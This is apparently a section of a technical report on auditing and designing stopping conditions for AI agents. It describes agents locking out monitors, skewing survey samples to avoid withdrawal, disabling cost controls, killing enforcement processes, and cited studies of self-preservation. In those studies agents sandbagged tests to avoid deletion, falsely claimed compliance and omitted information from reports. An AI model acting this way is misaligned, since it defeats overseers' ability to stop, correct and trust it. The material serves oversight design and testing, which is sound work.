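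A condition for resuming a system can also be impossible to meet. If the government had required proof that nobody could ever bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the model might never have returned. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model completely resistant to such bypasses. Blocking one known technique was achievable, but gives less assurance about techniques nobody has found yet.

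### Ending on a date or when conditions change

A sunset clause can end a system's permission on a fixed date or when a condition is met, such as staff being ready to take over. The system can't delay the date, but people's reliance on it can affect the decision to renew. Suppose a board votes every year to renew the scheduling agent's permission or let it end, and renewal has a 90% chance of passing each time. The agent will run for ten years on average. If the planners lose their skills and the chance rises to 98%, the average becomes fifty years.

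A date still has an advantage over a state of affairs, because someone has to act to keep the system running. If the hospital waits until 15 planners are ready, the agent continues by default. A clause can combine the two by ending the permission on a fixed date or when the staff are ready, whichever comes first. The board should then consider whether the planners' skills have declined since the last vote, and preferably include people who don't depend on the agent. (A later section covers permissions that expire technically, without relying on anyone to enforce the date.)

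Perez also proposes time limits for emergency stop orders. An order would expire after a short period unless the authorities showed again that it was necessary, and it would state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. While an expired permission leaves the hospital without its agent, an expired stop order allows the system to run again, so an official who misses the renewal deadline may put a dangerous system back into service.

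An end date also achieves little if the same body can start again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A court blocked it, and the department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later found that this did not violate the first court's ruling, which covered only the original order.

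In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a much more ambitious temporary system, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than humans and with powers of worldwide surveillance. It would prevent dangerous technologies, including more advanced AI, until people better understood how to develop them safely. That stopping condition depends on what people understand rather than on a date, but Goertzel added a time limit by requiring the Nanny to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

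The Nanny could affect whether either condition is met. If it restricted AI research too tightly, people might never learn enough to develop advanced AI safely, and after 200 years there might be no AI more intelligent than the Nanny to take over. This could happen even if the Nanny intended to hand over control, because its job includes preventing technologies that threaten its other goals, and its successor could appear to be one of those technologies.

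Someone would then have to decide whether to extend the deadline. If the Nanny could do so itself, the deadline would not constrain it. If people decided, they would do so after about eight generations under the Nanny's protection, when perhaps no one would still know how to manage without it.

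## How can an audit find a condition the agent can defeat?

Before switching on Goertzel's Nanny, people would want to know whether it could prevent its own handover. For more ordinary agents, an auditor can answer much of that question before deployment. The auditor lists every termination criterion, traces who can change its inputs, looks for states from which it can no longer be met, tests whether the agent acts differently when the criterion changes, and checks that a hard bound covers the whole loop.

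### What each criterion reads

The list should record what the code reads, which may differ from what the condition is about. The support desk's instruction mentions an empty queue, but the scaffold reads the monitor's report, and the two come apart once the monitor loses its login. Suppose the company has set three other criteria as well:

| Criterion | What the code reads | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
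| Stop when the queue is empty | The monitor's latest report | The agent, customers, the administrator |
| Stop after two million tokens | Token counts attached to the agent's messages | The agent, by writing more or less; its software, by leaving the counts out |
| Stop at 6 p.m. | The server's clock | Whoever administers the server |
| Withdraw the agent if its average rating falls below 3 out of 5 | Replies to a customer survey | Customers, and the agent if it chooses who gets the survey |

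The list should also include rules that people don't usually think of as stopping conditions, such as one that makes a scaffold end the turn when a reply contains no tool call.

To fill in the last column, the auditor starts from the value and works back through everything that feeds it: the program that calculates it, the files and logins that program needs, and the people who supply the data. The agent may be able to change the value indirectly, even if it can't edit a survey reply. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would rate the agent 2 and the other 40 would rate it 4. If all of them are surveyed, the average is 2.8 and the company withdraws the agent. If the agent sends the survey to only half of the unhappy customers, the average rises to 3.1 and the agent stays in use.

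An audit needs to cover everything the agent can change, including through other agents and people, so a list of its tools isn't enough. An agent with a general command line can change whatever its user account can change. If it can ask a second agent to replace credentials, it can also use the second agent's permissions, and if it can persuade an administrator, it can use some of the administrator's. If the audit misses a way the agent could affect a trigger, that trigger will look protected when it isn't, so it is safer to include doubtful routes.

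### Ability and incentive

An agent may be able to change a trigger but have no incentive to do so. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to distinguish the ability from the incentive. A diagram contains the agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise) and any other relevant variables. An arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second.

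Suppose the support desk has forty tickets in the morning and sixty more arrive after lunch. The agent earns a point for every ticket it resolves, and the run ends when the monitor reports an empty queue, or at midnight. One path through the diagram is then

decision → monitor's login → monitor's report → length of the run → tickets resolved → points

To find out whether the agent has an incentive to control the report, take its best decision, which here is to replace the credentials and lock out the monitor. Then change only the report, to what it would have been under a different decision, and leave everything else alone. With the monitor locked out, the agent resolves all hundred tickets. If the report arrived as though the old login still worked, the run would end before lunch with forty. The points differ, so the agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive.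 In symbols, the condition is

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the utility, X is the variable and X_d is the value X would have had under decision d. The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy, given what the agent can observe.

They prove that, in a diagram with one decision, some choice of numbers would create such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. Even with a path, the actual numbers may not create the incentive. For example, if no tickets arrived after lunch, the path would still exist, but the agent would earn forty points whatever the monitor reported.

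Suppose the company scores the agent at noon on the answers it has sent, and switches on the monitor afterwards. The monitor's report can no longer affect the score, so the agent has no incentive to control it. But if a customer reports a leaked password at eleven, and replacing the credentials earns a better score, every optimal policy replaces them, even if that locks the monitor out. The definition deliberately excludes such side effects.

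Removing the incentive therefore doesn't rule out a dead end. To be sure that the agent can't create one, a designer has to cut the first half of the path, from the decision to the trigger. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes that an agent can't cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, if no path leads from its decision to that outcome.

The method requires knowing the causal structure, and one arrow missing from the diagram can reverse the conclusion. It also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so an incentive worth one ticket looks the same as one worth sixty. The method covers only a single decision, but this is less serious than it sounds because that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. Nobody knows exactly what utility, if any, training has given language models, so for them the diagram shows only what an agent would have reason to do if it pursued its official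 objective.

### Looking for dead ends

Tracing permissions also gives the auditor the list of actions needed for the backward calculation that finds dead ends. Most real systems have too many states to list, but for each action that affects the trigger, the auditor can identify the action that would undo it and check that the agent would still have permission to undo it. On the support desk, sending a bulk message passes this check, but replacing the credentials fails unless the agent can reconnect the monitor.

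An audit that checks one action at a time can miss harmful combinations of actions. Suppose two accounts can each repair the monitor's login and restore the other account. The agent can safely close either one, but if it closes both, it can't reopen them.

The auditor can also take a suspicious action in a copy of the system, then ask a colleague to meet the stopping condition using only the agent's permissions. If the colleague succeeds, the condition can still be met after that action. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't be, because the colleague may have missed a way to do it.

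### Does the agent act differently when the rule changes?

An audit can test for an incentive directly by running two versions of the support shift that differ only in the monitor's credentials. In one, the monitor shares the credentials that the agent can replace. In the other, it has its own key. An agent that replaces credentials only because of the leaked password should do so equally often in both. If it does so more often when this silences the monitor, the trigger is affecting its choices. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% requires about 200 runs of each version.

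Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, designed two simple tests of whether a learning algorithm will change its own future inputs to make its task easier. Any rule that withdraws a model based on its measured performance, including rules for clinical models, raises this concern. Krueger et al. call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the algorithm behaves that way.

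In the first test, an algorithm predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the algorithm predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict. The algorithm is meant only to predict well now, so it passes if it doesn't do this.

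In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. Over many steps, an agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward counts and the agent should defect.

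Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training often failed, especially with many learners and frequent selection. This method trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well, so selection spread their behaviour even though no individual learner looked ahead. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs without any selection. It usually repeated its last action, so rewards that came from having cooperated before raised its estimate of the value of cooperating.

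The rewards were the same whether or not the researchers used selection. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests when a developer changes how it trains or selects an agent, even if the objective stays the same. For example, a hospital that regularly adopts whichever of several models has the best measured accuracy might select one that makes self-fulfilling predictions, even though nobody trained the models to influence treatment.

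Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's efforts to change its inputs benefit another. This mostly prevented failures in the simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. So an agent that passes a simple test may still fail in a more realistic setting.

### Matched tests for language-model agents

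Recent studies apply the same idea to language models. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to save a machine-learning run before a cost control terminates it. The official procedure is to export the results and request an extension, and the shortcut is to disable the control. The researchers made eight versions of every task, changing one feature at a time, and ran each version three times per model.

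The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the rules permitted the shortcut, they took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task, so its usefulness probably influenced them. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Neither describing the task as critical nor threatening the agent's existence increased the rate.

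This suggests that an audit should include runs in which the trigger is already impossible to reach, since agents may be most likely to interfere with controls when they can't finish any other way. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, blocking the official procedure led to shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Adding an approved way to report the obstacle reduced the number to 4.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut, but each had only 168 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.8%, which would mean about 180 shortcuts in ten thousand runs.

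In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. They looked for self-preservation, which they define as any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason for it.

One of their comparisons changes almost nothing except a termination criterion. An agent takes a short knowledge test. It deliberately gives wrong answers in 24% of episodes when scoring well means that it will be replaced and its weights deleted, and in 5% when nothing depends on the score. An auditor who ran only the first version might attribute all 24% to the threat.

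An agent's resistance may have little to do with its own survival. In another comparison, a coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Backing up the notes might prevent much of that resistance.

In the *SurvAIval* scenarios that varied one pressure at a time, agents blocked the outcome the person needed in 24% of episodes when it meant the agent's permanent deletion and 12% when it meant only a restricted mode. *Instrumental Choices* found no comparable effect from threatening the agent. The difference may be that in *SurvAIval*, following the person's wishes gets the agent deleted, whereas the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* mainly help with a task. A test should therefore attach the consequence to the trigger the auditor is concerned about. It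 should also use the exact model the company plans to deploy, because the overall rate of self-preservation ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler test for models that advise on their own retirement. The model receives the same performance figures twice, once as the deployed system facing termination and once as the candidate to replace it. If its recommendation depends on its role, it is biased, and the auditor can detect this without knowing which system is better.

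These tests show whether changing the rule changes what the agent does, which is what the auditor needs to know. They cannot establish a motive, since the agent may have misread its instructions, played a role it inferred from the scenario, or behaved better because it recognised a test.

### What a log can settle

After deployment, the auditor has records of real runs, but some questions about a trigger can't be answered from any record, however long. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, work out which requirements a finite record can settle, whatever happens afterwards. For the support desk, this gives the following:

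| Requirement | Can a finite log confirm it? | Can a finite log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never replaces the monitor's login | No | Yes, when the agent replaces it |
| The monitor eventually reports an empty queue | Yes, when the report arrives | No |
| The monitor reports an empty queue again and again, forever | No | No |
| The monitor reports an empty queue by 6 p.m. | Yes, when the report arrives | Yes, at 6 p.m. |

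The second row is the problem for termination criteria, because the missing report could always appear on the log's next line. The third row describes a desk that never closes and should repeatedly clear its queue. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, built a monitor for such requirements that gives a likelihood between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. They prove that it converges to the right answer if the time between one report and the next has a fixed limit, even an unknown one. The log can't confirm that the system has such a limit.

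A deadline lets an audit detect violations of the second requirement, but it also causes some false alarms. Suppose a healthy shift takes two hours on average and is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has already run. A six-hour deadline would wrongly flag about 5% of healthy shifts, and a nine-hour deadline about 1%. But if the agent locked out the monitor in the first ten minutes, nobody would know until the deadline passed, which would take more than eight hours with the nine-hour deadline.

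Alternatively, the auditor can give the monitoring program a model of what the agent can still do. If the search for dead ends has shown that the agent can't reconnect the monitor, the program can raise an alarm as soon as the agent replaces the login. This in effect replaces a requirement that no log can refute with one from the first row of the table. The alarm is only as reliable as the model, so it makes sense to keep the deadline as well.

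The value of such monitoring also depends on what the log records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested it on recorded attacks, concludes that this matters as much as the language for writing the rules. If the support desk's log shows only that the agent used its credentials tool, an alarm can't distinguish the monitor's login from any other.

The agent's own messages are less reliable than a tool log. In 35% of the episodes where Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. A tool log shows both, but in 13% of these episodes the agent called the expected tool and changed what it submitted, for example by leaving important information out of a report. When agents had to assess themselves or advise on their own future, checking which tools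 they had called caught only about a quarter of the self-preservation. An auditor therefore also has to read what the agent submitted, and should preferably keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

### Does the hard bound cover the whole loop?

If every other check misses a dead end, a hard bound still ends the run, provided it covers everything that can repeat. Hou and colleagues built a program called IAL-Scan that looks for uncovered loops in an agent's source code, without running the agent. It works as follows:

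1. Read the Python code and record its loops, retries, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits, along with any data that grows from one round to the next.
2. Add the connections that a framework makes behind the scenes. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file, and the framework may call it from somewhere else.
3. Join these facts into a graph and find the groups of points that can all reach one another. Each group is a feedback path that could repeat.
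4. Keep the paths that an agent can enter and that repeat costly actions or add to stored data. Drop ordinary loops, such as one that pages through a list.
5. Check whether an effective limit covers each remaining path, and report the path if none does.

A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, then reviews the candidates. It can remove a candidate but can't add one.

An auditor who finds a limit in the code should check that it covers the whole loop, because it may apply to only part of it. For example, a program might restart an agent until its work passes a check, with each attempt limited to 50 turns. A search of the code would find the 50-turn limit, but the number of attempts is unlimited. If the developer caps the attempts at ten, the run can still take 500 turns, so the auditor should multiply nested limits to find the limit on the whole run.

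A command that exits a loop can mislead in the same way. The open-source project bisheng contains the loop described earlier, which repeats as long as the model's replies request tools. Each time the model requests a web search, the function that runs the loop adds two messages to the conversation and sends it back to the model. The code contains a break command, but it exits only the inner loop that goes through the tool requests. Whether the outer loop ends still depends on the model, because the function doesn't limit time, rounds or tool calls.

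A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for a real one and tries again, with no limit on attempts. A model that kept returning empty replies would keep the loop running while the conversation grew.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories of agent code. It found 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, the loop had a limit that was hard to recognise, such as a counter outside the loop. Two further runs covered only 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, because the language model discarded different candidates each time. An auditor with enough time could skip the language model's filtering and review all 340 candidates by hand.

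Precision measures the share of reports that are right, not how many failures the tool missed. To look for misses, the researchers examined 239 places in the code that a coding agent or a plain language model had flagged but IAL-Scan had not. Seven were real failures. This search covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so it provides no evidence about misses in the other 6,285.

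The tool also leaves out some kinds of failure by design. It handles only Python programs built on eight frameworks and has limited support for stopping rules that depend on the state of outside systems. It doesn't look for loops that can be recognized as stuck only from their meaning, such as an agent that keeps rewording the same failed search. It also doesn't test whether a trigger can still be reached. If the support desk's loop had a cap of 10,000 turns, the tool would probably treat the loop as covered, even if the agent could lock out the monitor on turn 50 and spend the other 9,950 turns waiting.

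The bound also needs a live test, which the auditor can run in a copy of the system by switching off the trigger, starting a run and waiting for the limit. The agent should then stop, along with everything it started, including helper agents, background commands and scheduled jobs. If a scheduled job restarts the agent the next morning with its counters reset to zero, the bound limits each run but not the deployment as a whole.

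### Audit questions and evidence

| Question | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| What does each criterion read? | The code or setting that reads the value |
| Who can change that value? | The permissions of the agent, other agents and people, traced back to the original data |
| Could the agent gain by changing it? | A causal diagram showing whether a path runs from the decision through the trigger to the reward |
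| Can an action put the trigger out of reach? | A reachability calculation, or attempts to recover in a copy of the system |
| Does the agent act differently when the rule changes? | Matched runs of the deployed model, repeated after any change of model or training |
| How soon would someone notice a dead end? | A deadline, and alarms on trigger-disabling actions |
| Does a hard bound cover the whole loop? | A run with the trigger switched off in which everything stops on time |

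## Which designs keep the trigger out of the agent's reach?

An audit of the support desk would find that the agent can replace the monitor's login and that nothing else ends the shift. The company could withdraw that permission, but the agent may have a similar route that nobody has noticed. It is safer to add a second stopping condition that the agent's actions can't affect.

### Limits that count down

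The simplest stopping condition that an agent can't block is a hard limit on the number of steps. A short proof that it works uses a ranking function, which gives every state of a program a value that falls at each step and can't fall forever. Any program with a ranking function must therefore stop. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) traces the method to Turing in 1948.

Suppose the support agent gets 1,000 steps. The number of steps left is a ranking function, because it falls by one with each step and reaches zero whatever the agent does. The number of open tickets is not a ranking function, because it stays the same when the agent only reads a ticket, and a bulk message can raise it by sixty.

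A spending limit bounds the number of steps an agent can take only if every step has a minimum charge. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) notes that proving a process stops by finding a value that falls at every step works with natural numbers but not with rational or real numbers. For example, if an agent has $10 and each step costs half of what is left, the balance falls to $5, $2.50 and $1.25 but never reaches zero. Real prices don't shrink like this, but some steps are free, such as running a command on the agent's own machine, and an agent can repeat those without reaching the limit.

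*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) applies a step counter to a loop in which one language model drafts an answer and another criticises it. The loop ends if the critic approves, the drafts stop changing in meaning, a quality score stops rising, or the number of rounds reaches a maximum. A developer can switch off any of these rules except the maximum. Shrivastava proves that the loop always halts by the maximum round, even if an adversary writes the drafts. The proof depends only on the count rising by exactly one per round and the loop halting unconditionally at the maximum.

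Shrivastava's experiment relied heavily on that halt. Runs could stop only when the critic approved or when they reached the maximum of six rounds, and the average over 60 test questions was 6.0 rounds. The critic's approval did not shorten the average run, and without the maximum those runs might have gone on much longer.

A step counter guarantees termination only if each step ends. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes this an explicit condition of its termination proof. If a call to the model hangs on step 17, the counter stays at 17, so the agent also needs a time limit that can interrupt a step.

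Some systems also restore a counter. In the design by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a task that fails can send work back to an earlier task, which then gets all its attempts back. If each task had its own allowance of such repairs, two tasks could keep restarting each other forever. The design instead sets one allowance for the whole run, which is never restored. The ranking function is then a pair of numbers, repairs left and attempts left, compared by repairs first. A repair raises the number of attempts left but lowers the number of repairs left, so the pair still decreases. With three tasks, five attempts each and two repairs, the run makes at most 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 attempts.

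The same idea works on the support desk if the company allows only two bulk messages per shift. Suppose tickets arrive only as replies to those messages, and every step either closes a ticket or sends a message. The pair (messages left, open tickets) then falls at every step. With forty tickets at the start and sixty replies to each message, the shift takes at most 162 steps. Real customers also write in unprompted, so the desk still needs a plain counter.

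The count also has to survive a restart. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the saved repair count from their program to see whether a test would detect the change, the test never finished. They also found six bounds in their own work that were declared but not enforced.

### How high should the limit be?

A limit adds no protection if it is so high that a run always reaches another limit first. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave each run of its coding agents two million tokens and two hours. Runs of one agent, OpenHands, also had a $75 cost ceiling, which never ended a run. At an average price below $37.50 per million tokens, a run reaches the token limit before it costs $75.

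A limit that rarely takes effect may still be a good one. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), agents had 25 turns and 500,000 tokens to edit documents, and the best models finished within the turn limit in over 99% of runs. The same limit would have stopped an agent that would otherwise have kept running.

A tighter limit cuts off more work. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), most of the agents had a 300-second timeout, and a run that reached it scored zero, however much the agent had done. Shrivastava notes that a fixed cap can also waste rounds on easy questions. On the 60 test questions, stopping once the drafts no longer changed in meaning used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But this rule was no better than a well-chosen fixed cap, since always stopping after three rounds saved 53%.

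*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested limits of 75 to 150 steps on 217 questions chosen because agents tended to loop on them without answering. The software forced an answer at the limit, so every run produced one. Accuracy was 43.8% with 125 steps and 42.9% with 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Average token use rose by 19% from the lowest limit to the highest. Warning the agent once it had used 65% of its budget cut token use by about 12%. By contrast, the small models in the broken-search experiment often waited for the deadline when they could see it.

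Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the time limit for a written handover so that unfinished work isn't lost. If the limit is an hour and the reserve is five minutes, the agent works for 55 minutes and then has five to record what it has done, so the operator can still rely on the stated limit. Only a check of the finished work may run past the limit, because an interrupted check produces no result.

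### Permissions that expire unless someone renews them

A fixed limit ends a run even if everyone wants it to continue, while a renewable permission lets people extend the run a little at a time.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a design that keeps the trigger out of a very capable agent's reach. People run a remote operations centre that periodically sends the agent a new message permitting it to keep using its normal reward function. The centre signs each message with a private key that the agent doesn't have. A process in the agent's computational core checks for these messages. If they stop arriving, the process treats this as a press of the stop button, and the agent switches to a reward function for shutting down. People can therefore stop the agent just by telling the centre to stop sending messages.

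In this design, the agent stops if it receives nothing from the monitor. The original support agent kept running in that case, which is why cutting the monitor's connection was so harmful. If the agent needed fresh permission from the monitor every minute, cutting the connection would end its shift.

Holtman points out that an agent with the private key could build a fake centre and send itself valid messages. To get the key, the agent would have to either break the encryption, which Holtman considers possible in theory but very difficult, or steal the key from the real centre. Good security makes theft difficult but doesn't put the trigger out of the agent's reach. The agent could also persuade the people at the centre to keep sending messages, which wouldn't require the key.

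Holtman relies on the agent's incentive to protect its reward function, which includes the process that checks the messages. For an ordinary software agent, a company can put the check outside the agent's program. If the ticket system itself rejects an expired login, nothing inside the agent's program can extend the permission.

A lost message can stop an agent that should have continued. Suppose the centre sends a message every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. An agent that stops at the first missing message would run for less than two hours on average. If it stopped only after three missing messages in a row, it would run for nearly two years on average, and people would wait at most about three minutes for it to stop. Real outages often last longer than three minutes, so false stops would be more frequent than these averages suggest.

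Renewal can also become routine. If the centre sends its messages automatically, the agent will stop when the connection fails, but not when its operators have stopped paying attention. Asking a person to approve each renewal might help, but a supervisor who gets a request every 15 minutes will approve 32 in an eight-hour shift, probably without reading most of them. It may be better to automate the frequent messages and have a person review the agent's work once a day before renewing.

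### Watchdogs and stop signals

Engineers have long used a similar device, the watchdog timer. It counts down and restarts a machine unless the machine's own software resets the timer first, so the machine restarts if the software freezes.

A watchdog depends on a signal from the program it supervises, whereas Holtman's permission comes from outside that program. Because the support agent with the locked-out monitor hasn't frozen, it could keep resetting a watchdog all night while it waited for a report that would never come. The watchdog would detect the lockout if it reset only when the monitor logged in successfully.

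When a time limit runs out, another program has to end the agent's process. Unix-like operating systems, such as Linux and macOS, have two signals for this. SIGTERM is a request to stop, and a program can respond by saving its work or can ignore it. SIGKILL ends the process, and a program can't catch, block or ignore it, so only SIGKILL can enforce a hard time limit.

The usual practice is to send SIGTERM, wait, and then send SIGKILL if the program is still running. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, waits ten seconds by default, and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, waits thirty. Either wait is long enough to close a file, but a language model may need longer to write a handover, so the scaffold should ask for the handover well before the limit.

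Stopping abruptly can do damage. An agent that halts halfway through a refund may have paid the customer without recording it, and a self-driving car that cuts its motor in the fast lane is more dangerous than one that pulls over first. The designer of such a system has to define a safe state and make sure the system can reach it without the agent's cooperation.

On Unix-like systems, a program can normally kill any other program running under the same user account. An agent with a command line could therefore kill the program that enforces its time limit. Running that program under a separate account, or on another machine, prevents this.

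SIGKILL also doesn't stop child processes the agent started. If the agent launched a script that emails customers every hour, the emails continue after the agent is killed. Linux can put a process and its descendants in a control group and kill them all at once. This doesn't stop a job the agent scheduled on another machine, but an expired login can stop that job from using the ticket system.

Holtman found a related gap in a simulated car factory, where pressing the stop button should end the production of petrol cars. Some of the agents avoided building a second assembly line that nobody could stop. But none of them had an incentive to make a line for petrol *engines* stoppable, because the shutdown reward function counted only finished cars. Holtman suggests penalising sub-agents that can't be stopped, but notes that "sub-agent" and "stopped" are hard to define without leaving loopholes.

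### Refusing actions that disable the trigger

A hard bound ends the run, but it doesn't keep the original task possible. A supervisor can do that by blocking any action that would lead to a state from which the task can't be completed. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) applies this idea from control theory to reinforcement learning. The supervisor removes some actions, and the agent learns the best policy using the rest.

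In one example, a robot carries items to a buffer that holds one item, and a second robot empties the buffer. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps. If it picks one up while the buffer is full and the second robot breaks down, it may miss the deadline. A supervisor can't prevent a breakdown, so it can only forbid the first robot from picking anything up until the buffer is empty.

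In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) put a supervisor between a language model and its tools. Their system tracks what has happened with a Petri net, a diagram in which marks sit in places and each action moves, adds or removes marks. For example, a human approval adds a mark and a software deployment uses it up, so each approval permits only one deployment. The system runs a tool call only if the call matches an action in the net, a validator accepts the call's details, the marks the action needs are present, and the supervisor permits it.

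A supervisor is *safe* if no run it permits can reach a forbidden state. It is *nonblocking*, as in the factory theory, if a permitted path to a terminal state always remains. Terminal states include a finished task, but also those where the agent stops without acting or hands the task to a human. Gu and Zhu find the allowed states as follows:

1. List every state the system can reach, and remove the forbidden ones.
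2. Remove every state where an event that the supervisor can't refuse, such as a tool's result or a human decision, could lead to a removed state. Repeat until there are none left to remove.
3. Remove every state with no path to a terminal state through the states that remain.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

The supervisor then permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states. If the starting state is not among them, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, this supervisor permits everything that any safe and nonblocking supervisor could. The calculation happens before the run and may have to cover a very large number of states, but during the run the supervisor only has to look up the answer.

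On the six-state support desk, where the agent can't reconnect the monitor, step 3 removes the three locked-out states. The supervisor therefore blocks the agent from replacing the credentials and allows everything else, including endless bulk messages.

Now suppose a security team might replace the credentials at any moment. The supervisor can't prevent this, so step 2 removes every state with open tickets, including the starting state. The company can solve this by letting the agent hand over to a human at any time and counting the handover as a terminal state. But then the locked-out states are no longer dead ends, so the supervisor also lets the agent replace the credentials itself. The supervisor still guarantees that the run can end, but no longer that it can end with an empty queue.

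Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that writes a software patch, has it tested, scanned and approved, and then releases it. No release may go live during an incident. In their first designs, a release went live by itself some time after the agent started it. An incident could begin in between, so a safe supervisor had to block every release. Gu and Zhu then added a final publication step that the supervisor can refuse. With this step, the agent could release software, and the supervisor allowed 30 of the new model's 32 states.

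Another test used a script in place of a language model. In 10,000 simulated runs at each setting, a hidden instruction made the script try to deploy immediately with a probability of up to 50%. The system blocked every unauthorised deployment and completed every task, but it also refused about 1.5 legitimate actions per run because the script proposed them too early. With a classifier that only looked for malicious instructions, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even when there was no hidden instruction, because the script sometimes tried to deploy before getting approval.

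The script always proposed the right next step after a refusal, but a language model might give up or keep asking. The missing approval was also enough on its own to block each premature deployment, so the test provides no evidence about the supervisor's own refusals.

A supervisor can refuse an action but can't make the agent take a different one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites the classical result that programs that monitor a run can enforce only safety properties, so they can't enforce a requirement that the agent eventually finish. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, similarly concludes that blocking unsafe actions doesn't by itself ensure an agent completes its task safely.

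Refusals can prolong a run. In a small example from Gu and Zhu, an agent can go straight to its goal or enter a side room, where it may keep proposing a forbidden action that the supervisor refuses. If the agent tries to enter half the time and, once inside, proposes the forbidden action 99% of the time, their formula gives an average of 51 calls to the model, compared with two if the supervisor keeps it out of the room. With a limit of 60 calls, about 28% of runs would reach the limit in the room. A step limit should therefore count refused proposals too, and reaching it should lead to a handover.

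Another approach is to check a whole plan before the agent starts. *Soteria* (2026) verifies that required follow-up actions, such as reading a file back after writing it, occur on every path through the plan that counts as complete. On the Toolathlon benchmark, the system completed 9.3% to 18.6% of tasks, depending on the model, and never broke the rules. The best agent without safeguards completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. In conversations, the system must replan after every message, which makes it more expensive than the alternatives.

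All these guarantees depend on an accurate model. Gu and Zhu list ways theirs could fail. The initial state might include an approval that nobody gave, the software might mistake the deletion of a live database for the deletion of a test copy, or the agent might call the deployment service directly from a command line. Their proof that the guarantee carries over to the real system covers safety but not nonblocking. If the model wrongly assumed that the support agent could reconnect the monitor, the supervisor would let the agent lock the monitor out.

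### Redesigning the support desk

The company can combine these designs and still use the empty queue as the sign of success, but it first has to make sure the agent can't empty the queue by deleting tickets. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check *vacuous* if it passes when the thing it is supposed to check is missing, and they found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent loops. The monitor should therefore also confirm, from a log the agent can't edit, that every ticket received a reply.

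The monitor gets its own read-only login, which the agent has no permission to change. The agent can then replace a leaked password without affecting the stopping condition.

The monitor also has to report a failed login instead of staying silent. Under Bhardwaj and colleagues' rule for checks that fail to run, the agent should try again if the cause is something it was responsible for, but the run should stop and report an error if the cause is something the agent was never allowed to touch. The monitor's login now belongs to the company, so after three failed logins in a row the scaffold pauses the agent and alerts an administrator.

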